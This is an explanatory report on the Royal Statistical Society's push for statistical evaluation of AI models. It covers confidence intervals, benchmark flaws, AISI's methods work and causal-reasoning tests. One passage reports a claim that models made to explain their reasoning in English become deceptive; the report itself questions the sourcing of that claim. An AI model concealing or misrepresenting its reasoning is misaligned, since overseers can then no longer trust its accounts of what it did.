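# The Royal Statistical Society on evaluating AI and testing claims about it

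## The call for a national centre to evaluate AI, 2023 to January 2025

The Royal Statistical Society (RSS), a charity, is the UK's learned society and professional body for statisticians and data scientists. It accredits university degrees, grants chartered status to practitioners and advises government on the use of data. In 2023 it had over 10,000 members. That year it took the position that people who claim an AI system works or is safe should give the public the kind of evidence required for a new medical treatment, and its position has changed little since.

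Much of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. *AI is Statistics*, a Royal Statistical Society paper of March 2026, describes them as complex statistical models that pick out patterns in vast amounts of text and use them to repeatedly predict the next word. Developers usually advertise an LLM by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone can use to compare models. The score comes from a sample of questions, so a different sample would have given a slightly different score. A confidence interval expresses this variation as a range. If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. The interval does not account for distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use. A tool that reads scans well from one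 hospital's new machines may do badly on scans from another hospital's old ones, even if the interval around its test score is narrow.

Ministers launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes its job as examining and testing new types of advanced AI so that the state would know what each new model could do. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the same initials.

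### Medicine as the model

The campaign opened on 21 June 2023 with the Royal Statistical Society's *Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology White Paper* (2023). In the white paper, the government proposed to leave AI to existing regulators. The Society doubted that dividing the work among them would be enough, but its first concern was that the government had not addressed evidence standards or evaluation methods. The Society wrote that a user should be able to judge how far to trust both the developer's claims about a system and the system's conclusion in the case at hand.

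The Society cited thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, as a warning. It said that before the disaster, claims that a drug was safe and effective rested on authority rather than properly controlled trials. It thought AI was in much the same position.

A developer can honestly claim that its product works and still be wrong. Suppose a hospital installs software that reads scans, and over the next year its doctors miss a fifth fewer cancers. The software may be the reason, but so may a new consultant, a better scanner or a run of tumours that happened to be easy to see. A randomised controlled trial assigns scans at random to the software or to the usual reading, in the same clinic over the same months. The new consultant and the better scanner then help both groups alike, so any remaining difference comes from the software or from chance,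 and a statistician can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. Trialists also choose the outcome and the analysis before they see any results, so nobody can later pick the measure that makes the product look best.

The RSS held up two British successes as examples. The first was the Health Technology Assessment programme. By the early 1990s the health service was funding many trials but had no centre of expertise on how to weigh costs against benefits, so it set up the programme in 1993 to provide that expertise. The second was RECOVERY, the Covid-19 platform trial. A platform trial compares several treatments with one shared group of patients on usual care, and its organisers can drop a treatment that fails and add another without starting again. RECOVERY ruled out hydroxychloroquine and showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, worked. The Society credits the trial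 with saving possibly a million lives.

This comparison draws on two different arrangements. After thalidomide, governments made companies prove their drugs before selling them. The 1993 programme spent public money on finding out which treatments were worth using, and on doing that research well. The RSS wanted something like the 1993 programme, with research councils paying for standing centres on AI evaluation, modelled on the centres that study clinical trial methods. It left the stages of product review to each sector's regulators.

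The comparison is imperfect because a supplier can alter an AI product overnight, whereas dexamethasone remains the same molecule. One LLM may also have very different uses, such as drafting emails in one office and advising patients in another. The Society recognised at least part of this problem, since it wanted scrutiny to depend on whether a system recommends, informs, decides, creates or entertains, and on the consequences of its use.

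### Ten million pounds and six faults

In September, the Royal Statistical Society's *Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023), written for an inquiry into LLMs, asked for a Centre for AI Evaluation with an initial £10 million. It also sought £250 million over three years for open-source developers and computing power. The centre would develop its methods through practical work, such as helping public-sector teams decide whether and how to use an AI model. The government already had a taskforce with priority access to some companies' models. The RSS welcomed this but thought it fell short of the scale of the problem.

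The submission lists six faults in the way people evaluate LLMs, a list the Society repeated in 2024 and again in 2026:

- Benchmarks tend to cover narrow tasks and overlook how a model performs across the wider range of uses.
- Evaluators share no standard criteria, so comparing one study's results with another's can mislead.
- Test data often lack the variety of real language, and a model that does well on them may struggle in practice.
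- Many evaluations are single checks before release, though the systems go on changing afterwards.
- Regulators, product teams and the people a system affects all need to understand the results, and explaining them to such different audiences is hard.
- Methods for assessing bias and fairness often miss subtle biases, along with their legal and ethical implications.

The RSS gave no figures for how common any of these faults was. Its submission lists confidence intervals among the things statisticians can contribute, but they would not fix these faults. If a benchmark is narrow and unrepresentative, its score measures the wrong thing, even with a confidence interval around it.

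Its main example, software that reads medical scans, shows what a statistician would add more clearly than the list does. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. In an invented example, a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reads 10,000 scans, 100 of which show disease. It finds 90 cases and misses 10. It clears 9,405 of the 9,900 healthy scans and raises false alarms on the other 495. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is (90 + 9,405) ÷ 10,000, or about 95%. The table compares this system with a version adjusted to flag more scans and with a program that always answers "healthy".

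| Invented system | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 95% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 95% |
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 90% | 95 | 5 | 990 | 90% |
| Always "healthy" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99% |

Ranking the three programs by accuracy puts the useless one first and the one that finds the most disease last. This happens because 99 people in 100 are healthy, so their scans mostly determine the score.

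Choosing between the first two rows is harder. The adjustment detects five more sick people but falsely flags 495 more healthy ones, or 99 false alarms for each extra case. Whether that is worth it depends on what follows an alarm, such as a second scan or an operation, and no formula settles it. Even at the first setting, only 90 of the 585 people flagged (about 15%) are ill.

The Society added two conditions that a table like this leaves out. First, the software must generalise. If sensitivity fell to 75% at a hospital with older scanners, the missed cases would rise from 10 to 25. Second, the software should be compared with doctors, who also make mistakes. Finding 90 of the 100 cases would be an improvement if doctors would have found 80 on the same scans, but worse than current practice if they would have found 95. The RSS also expected different standards for a program that answers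 yes, no or maybe and one that gives a recommendation to a medical professional.

### The panel before Bletchley Park

*Evaluating artificial intelligence* (Tarran, 2023) presents edited highlights of a public debate the Society held the day before the summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had just announced AISI. Andrew Garrett, the Society's president, chaired the event and compared the announcement with what the Society had requested. He said the institute arguably met the call for investment in evaluation, and that there was also money for computing. But he had seen little sign of practitioners in the debate and heard no mention of data science skills for regulators.

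The panellists, speaking for themselves, were unenthusiastic. Martin Goodson, a data scientist, called an evaluation institute "a really, really bad idea". He asked why the state should test big technology firms' software for free when drug companies spend billions on clinical trials. He thought it insulted British science to check American products when the country could build its own. He also doubted that the institute would work, because it could test only what developers chose to submit. Testing more than that would require a licensing regime, which he considered impossible when teenagers were making AI systems in their bedrooms.

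Goodson has a good case against a publicly funded body that checks companies' products, but the RSS had asked mainly for something else. Drug firms pay for their trials but do not set the standards for a good trial alone, and the knowledge behind those standards came largely from publicly funded research. Public money also paid for much of RECOVERY. No company had much reason to fund a big trial of dexamethasone, which had long been out of patent. AI developers likewise have little reason to invent sound tests that may make their products look bad, even though every buyer would benefit. The RSS's proposal would still overlap somewhat with what Goodson opposes, because a centre that built its expertise by helping public bodies choose software would sometimes help suppliers too.

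The objection applies more strongly to the AI Security Institute (AISI) itself. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes independent evaluators as constructive partners to developers, who can use the feedback to strengthen their safeguards. That is close to the free product development Goodson complained of, though the state does get something in return, including early warning of what new models can do.

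Mihaela van der Schaar, an AI researcher, worried about who would do the testing. She pointed out that many professors also work for technology companies, so an institute that hired them could end up with the same people building AI and declaring it safe. She wanted a very big separation between the two roles. Detlef Nauck, who ran AI research at the telecoms company BT, wanted everyone who builds an AI system to document the data and tests behind it, without waiting for an institute.

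Two of the panel's points were statistical. Goodson described contamination, which occurs when researchers publish benchmarks on the internet and developers train LLMs on that material. A high score may then reflect questions that were already in the training data. He said that if there had to be an institute, it should create test sets and never publish them. Mark Levene, of the National Physical Laboratory, compared AI output with a blood test, where a patient should get an interval and not just one number. Levene's interval applies to a single answer, unlike the interval around a test score, and the Society's two questions from June call for one of each. In the scan example, 90 detections out of 100 cases give a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of roughly 83% to 94%. That range helps a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but it doesn't measure how uncertain the software's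 answer is for an individual patient.

### From a centre to a unit to a statutory body

In June 2024 the RSS formed an AI Task Force to plan its work on AI. Several of its specialist sections had been dealing with AI separately, and the *AI Task Force* terms of reference gave four sections a seat each. The terms also called for a substantial share of members working in industry, and let the chair speak for the Society on AI. Donna Phillips chairs the group, with Janet Bastiman as vice chair. It has four subgroups, for policy and ethics, evaluation, practitioners, and communications. Evaluation is the largest, with nine members listed on the RSS's *AI Task Force* web page. The evaluation subgroup aims to guide the field in measuring the performance and impact of AI models, and to help members build more reliable ones, according to the RSS's *An Update from our AI Task Force*.

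With AISI now in place, the Royal Statistical Society reduced its request. After the general election of July 2024, its briefing *Balancing AI Innovation and Regulation* asked AISI to fund a unit of statisticians and data scientists who would develop new evaluation methods. The briefing did not specify an amount, and it no longer included practical help for public-sector teams. It reused the scan example, the six faults and the 1993 precedent almost word for word. The Society praised Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests on models, as a strong first step. In October the Royal Statistical Society (2024) made the same request to Chi Onwurah, the new chair of the Commons science committee.

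The Royal Statistical Society's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a position paper by the Task Force, responded on 22 January to a government plan for expanding the use of AI. Most of the paper concerns organisations that buy AI tools. The Task Force observed that few organisations will ever build an advanced model but nearly all will need to judge the tools they buy and monitor them in use, and it said the government's plan had too little on either. It also wanted more detail on how AISI would be enabled to build its evaluation infrastructure. In a single sentence, it suggested the much bigger step of making AISI a statutory body, responsible for ensuring that all AI in the UK, or run on UK citizens' data, is ethical and auditable.

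That is a regulator's job, and a very large one. The proposal was far less well prepared than the case for a methods unit. The Task Force did not estimate the cost, say what powers the job would need or explain how anyone would test for "ethical", a term at least as vague as "fairness", which the Society had called hard to define in 2023. Three months before the proposal, AISI's own staff had judged the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

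### What AISI has done about methods

AISI has since done much of what the RSS wanted on methods. It began publishing under the heading "Science of Evaluations" in December 2024, according to the dates in the AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations*, and by 2026 it had a team with almost the same name.

Its most plainly statistical work, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), starts from the Society's own complaint that most evaluation reports give no measure of uncertainty. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical model that scores 82% against a safety threshold of 80%. If that score came from 200 questions, the 95% interval would run from about 76% to 87%, so nobody could say with confidence that the model had met the threshold.

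Their remedy is a hierarchical model. For tasks with right or wrong answers it relates the probability of success, p, to the conditions of the test:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ

The Xs are test conditions, such as the LLM, the subject and the amount of reasoning effort, and each β measures how much that condition matters. "Hierarchical" means that the analysis accounts for how answers are grouped within questions and questions within subjects, and uses data from related groups to help estimate each one. The estimate for a subject with only a dozen questions draws partly on results from similar subjects, so one lucky run changes it less. The method can work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which matters when a single task may cost hundreds of dollars. In *HiBayES*, the AI Security Institute acknowledges that when it compared two LLMs this way, the differences were similar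 to those from ordinary t-tests, though the analysis gave a fuller picture of the uncertainty.

Later work deals with how the tests are run. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* offered a way to check the reliability of AI models that grade other models' answers. In 2026 the institute's *Optimal stopping* introduced a free tool that keeps testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. In trials it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs, though an evaluator who had planned few runs would save less.

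Many published scores do not state how much text an AI agent could process before testers cut it off. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reported that when testers raised this limit from 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) to 50 million, the length of hacking task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours. A confidence interval around the first figure would not have indicated the second. This illustrates the second fault the Society identified, since two laboratories using different limits could publish incompatible scores for the same model and both be right.

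AISI has also acted on two of the older suggestions. Some of its results come from what it calls its private cyber tasks, which are similar to Goodson's unpublished test sets. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of ten members, including AISI, completed its first shared guidance in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to use enough questions to detect a real difference, watch for contamination, and test under conditions close to actual use. It covers only automated tests and does not explain how to interpret the results, which is where buyers most need help.

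AISI has largely done what the July 2024 briefing asked for. It may well have done so without prompting from the RSS, since its own testers needed these tools. Less has come of the 2023 proposal. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, which runs to October 2026, lists much work on cyberattacks, biology and the behaviour of the most advanced models. It also lists studies of voters and workplace productivity, but no title on fairness between demographic groups, the sixth fault on the Society's list. It has little made for a hospital choosing software to read scans.

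AISI has not gained a statutory footing either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it still has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, much as Goodson had predicted. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Parliament would have to legislate to give it a right of access.

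## What an AI performance claim should report: the March 2026 paper

Until 2026 the Society had argued mostly about who should test AI and who should pay for it. In *AI is Statistics*, published on 2 March 2026, the Royal Statistical Society gave more attention to what a test should show. The paper is the work of its AI Task Force and makes nine recommendations, four of which deal with evidence that a system works:

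- Under recommendation 3, the government would invest in collaborations with industry and academia to develop new statistical methods of evaluation.
- Under recommendation 4, anyone using AI for high-stakes decisions would check whether the system is working on data similar to its training data, and would show how it performs under distribution shift. High stakes means effects on people's health, liberty, reputation or finances.
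- Under recommendation 6, regulators would share one statistical framework. It would require uncertainty quantification (stating how far a result could be wrong), subgroup analysis (separate results for different groups) and robustness testing (checking how much results change when inputs change slightly).
- Under recommendation 7, public bodies that use AI would give open evidence of its performance, including the assumptions behind that evidence and its limitations.

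Recommendation 3 names no sum, unlike the 2023 proposal for a centre.

The Society argues that a fluent answer from an LLM is no sign of a correct one, because LLMs work by prediction. It says people who buy, use or regulate these systems therefore need to think more like statisticians, and warns that a single accuracy figure can mislead if it comes without measures of uncertainty or robustness.

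### What a score of 84% leaves out

In an invented example, models A and B answer the same 500 questions. A gets 420 right (84%) and B gets 405 (81%), and A's supplier advertises a three-percentage-point lead.

The standard error is the typical distance between a score on a sample of questions and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar ones. For answers that are either right or wrong it is

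SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. For A this gives √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 500), or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so A's runs from 80.8% to 87.2% and B's from 77.6% to 84.4%.

The two intervals overlap, and many readers would declare a draw at that point. They would be using the wrong test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models question by question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so a hard batch pulls both scores down together and much of that luck cancels out of the difference. Suppose both models got 380 questions right and both got 55 wrong. Of the other 65, A alone was right on 40 and B alone on 25. The gap is (40 − 25) ÷ 500, or 3 points, and its standard error is

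√(40 + 25 − (40 − 25)² ÷ 500) ÷ 500

which is again about 1.6 points. The interval for the gap runs from −0.15 to 6.15 points. It includes zero, just, so the lead could still be luck.

| Invented result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 80.8% to 87.2% |
| Model B | 81% | 77.6% to 84.4% |
| A's lead, had they sat different tests | 3 points | −1.7 to 7.7 points |
| A's lead on the same questions | 3 points | −0.15 to 6.15 points |
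| Model A on a subgroup of 50 questions | 70% | 57% to 83% |

If the models had disagreed less often, with 25 questions favouring A and 10 favouring B, the scores would still be 84% and 81%, but the interval would run from 0.7 to 5.3 points and A's lead would be fairly convincing. A buyer who sees only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart. At the original rate of disagreement, a test would need about 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three points.

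The last row of the table shows the kind of result that recommendation 6 would reveal. Suppose 50 of the questions were in Welsh, and A got 35 of them (70%) right, compared with nearly 86% of the other 450. The gap is about 16 points, with an interval from roughly 2 to 29, so A is probably worse in Welsh, but the problem could be slight or serious. Narrowing the Welsh interval to five points either side would take around 320 Welsh questions. The Society does not say how large a subgroup sample should be, and a regulator that required subgroup analysis without a minimum size would receive many estimates too imprecise to act on. It would also receive some false alarms, because a tester who checks 20 groups at the 95% level should expect about one apparent gap even if no real one exists.

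All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Miller points out that reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. On one such test, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence. Tripling A's standard error would widen its interval to roughly 74% to 94%.

### Which methods an outsider can use

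The Society names about a dozen techniques that go beyond intervals, most in a sentence or less. Whether a hospital or regulator can use them depends on how much access it has to the model. Someone testing a proprietary model can usually send it inputs and read its outputs, but the developer keeps the training data and the model's internal parameters private.

Bootstrapping uses only the test results. A tester draws 500 questions at random from the 500 in the test, allowing repeats, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. The tester recalculates the score for that draw, then repeats the process a few thousand times to see how much the score varies. For a plain percentage, this gives nearly the same interval as the formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary there. It is more useful for complicated scores that have no simple formula.

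Shapley values divide a prediction among the facts that went into it. An invented lending model gives an average applicant a 50% chance of approval. For one applicant, knowing only their income raises the figure to 70%, knowing only their repayment record raises it to 60%, and knowing both raises it to 90%. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. The repayment record gets 15, and the two add up to the 40-point rise. A tester can calculate this from the model's outputs alone, although the number of combinations doubles with every extra fact. The values describe what moved the model's prediction, but they don't show that a higher income causes people to repay.

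Counterfactual analysis examines what would have happened if one thing had been different. In its simplest form, a tester changes only an applicant's sex and checks whether the decision changes. The do-calculus, also on the Society's list, is a set of rules devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Given a diagram of what causes what, a statistician can use the rules to determine whether observational data can reveal the effect of an action. For example, if an AI system's finding that a drug saves lives is based on higher survival among patients who took it, the statistician can check whether adjusting for age would be enough to support the finding. This doesn't require access to the system, but it does require agreement on the diagram, which is usually the hard part.

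The remaining methods need more than a model's outputs. An ensemble is a set of models that a developer trains on the same task from different random starting points or different portions of the data. Where the models disagree, the answer is uncertain. Few organisations could afford to train even one leading LLM. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs only one trained model. During training, developers often switch off a random share of a network's units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. With Monte Carlo dropout, they keep doing this after training and run the same input through the model many times. Widely scattered results suggest that the answer is uncertain. The Society describes such techniques as mimicking adversarial attacks, but the comparison is loose because dropout disturbs a model at random, while an attacker searches for the most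 damaging change.

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if one training example had carried slightly more weight in training, without retraining the model. They require both the training data and the model's parameters. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the training data, such as a child's scan sent to software trained on adult scans. Some detection methods use the network's internal activity, and others compare the input directly with training examples.

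Outsiders also cannot apply mechanistic interpretability, which traces the computation inside a network, to closed models. *METER* (2026), which tests causal reasoning, traced how information moved through the open Qwen and LLaMA models but could not do the same for GPT or Gemini.

Recommendation 4 has this problem. A hospital can measure how an LLM performs on its own unusual cases, but it can't establish whether those cases resemble training data it has never seen. The Society notes that the public generally has no description of the datasets behind modern models, and that statisticians need to extend their tools to deal with this. It also suggests that government buyers make suppliers describe how representative their training data are and what biases the data contain. But none of the nine recommendations would require developers to give outside testers access to their models, and without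 that access, much of the list is useful mainly to developers.

### Where SAFE comes from

The Society also proposes that evaluators assess whether AI is SAFE: secure, accurate, fair and explainable. It doesn't define the four words or give a source for the acronym. The likely source is Paolo Giudici, a statistician at the University of Pavia whom the Society lists in the Task Force's evaluation subgroup. The university's *Secure, Accurate, Fair, Explainable Artificial Intelligence (SAFE-AI)* project uses the same words in the same order and, like the Society, aims at an integrated score. In an earlier version, recorded in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the S stood for "Sustainability".

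The published metrics grew out of credit scoring, and all of them compare rankings. Giudici, in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, defines the one for accuracy, Rank Graduation Accuracy (RGA), using the Lorenz curve that economists use to plot inequality. A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Five people borrow money and two default. A lender lines them up from the lowest predicted risk to the highest, and the defaulters turn out to be third and fifth. The running total of defaults along the line is 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, which sums to 4. A perfect model would have put both defaulters at the end (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, a sum of 3), and the worst possible model would have put them at the front (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, a sum of 9). Then

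RGA = (worst − actual) ÷ (worst − perfect) = (9 − 4) ÷ (9 − 3) ≈ 0.83

A perfect ranking scores 1, a fully reversed one scores 0, and random guesses average 0.5. When the outcome is yes or no, as here, RGA is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid.

The framework measures "secure" with a robustness metric, which applies the same rank comparison to predictions before and after someone disturbs the data. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another Pavia publication, states that the framework essentially equates security with robustness. In its test on a model of salary growth at a bank, swapping the top 5% of the input values with the bottom 5% gave a robustness of 0.76 under the rank metric and 0.04 under an alternative that compares the sizes of the predictions. The same model therefore looks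 fairly robust or barely robust depending on the formula, and neither number is much evidence of whether a determined attacker could manipulate it. The metric is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its output is usually a paragraph of text, which someone has to grade before anyone can rank it.

### One score or several

The Society says one advantage of statistical evaluation is that the four qualities can be combined into a single assessment score, with statistical tests supplying objective thresholds. This fits badly with its warning about single accuracy figures, although the warning concerns figures that lack measures of uncertainty or robustness, and a combined score could include both. But for months after the March paper came out, the combined score in Giudici's own programme had no interval. In August, Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) wrote in *Confidence regions for SAFE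 AI compliance scores* that researchers had so far reported it as a point value, and used bootstrapping to supply the intervals.

The March 2026 paper's results give a better reason for doubt, because the overall score depends heavily on the rule for combining its components. One model of German credit data scored 0.380, 0.535, 0.631 or 0.699 under four different rules. Each interval was less than 0.08 wide, so the choice of rule mattered far more than sampling error. A second model beat the first under all four rules, which suggests that such scores can be useful for ranking models. They are much less useful for deciding whether a product meets a fixed threshold. A statistical test can show whether a score is above 0.6, but someone still has to decide that 0.6 is good enough, which is a judgement about acceptable harm.

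The combined score also leaves out fairness, which "remains less formalized" than the other qualities, according to *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026). Any average also lets a strength offset a weakness. A system that scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for robustness and 0.3 for fairness has the same average as one that scores 0.7 for each, but no regulator should treat them alike. One idea from Sokolov and colleagues is worth borrowing. A product passes if its whole interval lies above the threshold, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and is otherwise undecided.

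### Does the conclusion follow from the title?

The Society's people present the title as a slogan. Everett (2026), writing in *Quarterly Policy Blog* as head of policy, said the purpose was to make a provocative case that could start conversations. Real World Data Science's *Call for Submissions* (2026), on a website the Society runs, acknowledges that the phrase simplifies a complex subject and invites writers to challenge it.

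Much of the paper still relies on the premise that AI is statistical. The Society says that AI systems are fundamentally probabilistic, so overseeing them requires an understanding of how reliably they work and how their failures vary. In *AI is statistical. That matters*, Phillips likewise argues that judging AI requires statistical precision because AI is pattern recognition. This inference is weak because what a thing is made of doesn't determine how to test it. A steel cable contains no statistics, yet engineers break a sample of cables to judge the rest of the batch. A developer could also respond to the Society by switching off the randomness in a model's replies and claiming that this solves the problem.

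Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows why that reply fails. He splits the variance of a test result into two parts:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's changing answers

Even if a model always gives the same answer to a given question, its score still varies with the choice of questions. In Wang's example, two such models take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Each score has a standard deviation of 5 questions, so a lead of two is not meaningful evidence that the second model is better. Removing the randomness from a model's answers can also fail to reduce the total variance. In a true-or-false example of Miller's, it triples the variance from the choice of questions, which exactly offsets the variance it removes.

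The need for statistics therefore comes from testing. Anyone who tests a system on some cases and makes a claim about others is inferring from a sample, whether the system is an LLM, a rulebook or a doctor. This reasoning supports recommendations 6 and 7 better than the paper's title does, and it would still apply if the way AI works changed completely.

*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly across that population. The choice of questions adds no uncertainty if only the fixed set matters, as in Wang's examples of a driving theory test with published questions and a famous open problem. For most purchases the wider population matters more, but the benchmark's questions are not a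 random sample of the buyer's work.

### Next words and causes in late 2026

The Society describes LLMs as systems that repeatedly predict the next word, which leaves out much of how developers now make them. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes how developers usually make "reasoning" models. They first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results such as correct answers. The finished model still produces one fragment of a word at a time, so the Society's description is accurate about the output. But the later training favours words that lead to a reward, and these may not be the most likely continuation of ordinary text. The Society partly allows for this by saying that AI tries to predict the "optimal" response.

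The paper's claim that many AI systems lack the ability to reason about cause and effect has held up less well, at least for the best LLMs. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave models invented stories with matching data and asked which things tend to occur together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened under different circumstances. When the data could not settle a question, the right response was to decline to answer. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with a definite right answer. Each run had only about 34 such tasks, so a 95% interval would extend from roughly 84% to 99%, but even 84% is hard to reconcile with an inability to reason about causes.

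Models do worse when they must find the evidence themselves. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, simulated failing production systems, such as a greenhouse with falling yields. A model had 15 experiments to work out which of about 25 controls to change, and by how much. To succeed, it had to recover at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the causes correctly. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in fewer than 4%. When Chen and colleagues told the models which cause and effect to examine, Opus answered 98% of the questions correctly, Gemini 96% and Astra 62%. The fixed stages of that set-up seem to have suited Astra badly.

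Sceptics have other evidence. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), the top score on open-ended "what if" questions was only 64.62, achieved by GPT-5.5, an older model. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) attributes recent gains on causal tests to better pattern completion over causal-sounding text, and reports that performance drops sharply when testers rename the variables. That explanation fits the newest tests less well, because Leban and colleagues found stable results after swapping the stories and names, and Chen and colleagues assigned causal roles at random so that background knowledge would not help.

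Some of the worst results are weak evidence about what the models can do. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every GPT model tested scored about 50% on a set of yes-or-no counterfactual questions, no better than guessing. A random forest, a standard method that finds patterns but does not model causes, scored 79%. If surface patterns are enough to reach 79%, the questions are probably a poor measure of causal reasoning.

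Recommendations 3, 4, 6 and 7 would still apply even if LLMs reasoned perfectly about causes, because a hospital would still need to know how often the software is wrong about its own patients. Astra's scores of 96%, 62% and 43% on tests described as measuring causal reasoning are a good argument for recommendation 4. Recommendation 5, which would revise the government's AI Playbook to reflect the statistical nature of LLMs, depends much more on the description being right. Civil servants who read in a revised Playbook that LLMs can only spot correlations would underestimate the systems they already use.

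## How far published AI tests show the faults the Society describes

In its March 2026 paper, the Royal Statistical Society calls the evaluation of LLMs "fragmented, model dependent and inadequate" and describes the test data as unrepresentative. It cites no data for either statement. Much of the passage repeats what the Society told the Lords in 2023, when it welcomed the Foundation Model Taskforce's priority access to models. AISI had replaced that taskforce more than two years before the paper came out, so the passage is partly out of date.

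The paper has another sourcing lapse. The Society states that OpenAI research has shown that forcing models to explain their thinking in English leads to deception. Its source is "GPT-6: The AI That Thinks in Its Own Secret Language", a post on Medium, where anyone can publish. OpenAI did not release GPT-6 until September 2026, according to Marie (2026) in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. The claim is worth checking against OpenAI's own papers before repeating it. The Society uses it to support a call for research into the inner workings of models, so the lapse doesn't affect the criticism of tests. Other researchers have since gathered figures on that criticism.

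### What 445 benchmark papers report

The largest count comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Oxford. The review began with 46,114 papers published in 2024 or earlier at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an LLM screened out all but 522. Then 29 specialists read these 522 and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark and reported how LLMs performed on it.

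Only 16.0% of the 445 papers, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) adds that claims of superiority could be due to chance. Some could, but a 20-point lead over 5,000 questions is real even if nobody runs a test. The 16% figure shows that authors rarely help readers judge a lead, but we can't use it to work out how many leads are false.

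The review also supports the complaint about unrepresentative data. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks included any questions picked at random from a defined range of tasks, and 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to get. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will calculate with awkward ones.

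A further problem is construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual statistical check. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and their scores should correlate less with scores on tests of something else.

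The review has its own measurement problems. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement scored 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The sample also misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most widely advertised. Not every benchmark did badly. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a popular problem set, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, and its creators had reported results over several runs with standard deviations.

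### Wrong answer keys and leaked solutions

An interval around a test score is calculated on the assumption that the answers were marked correctly. SWE-bench Verified, which was a standard measure of coding ability for about 18 months, shows how risky that assumption can be. It consists of 500 real faults from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers vetted the problems, with three checking each one.

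OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. First, many of the hidden tests reject correct repairs. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem's description.

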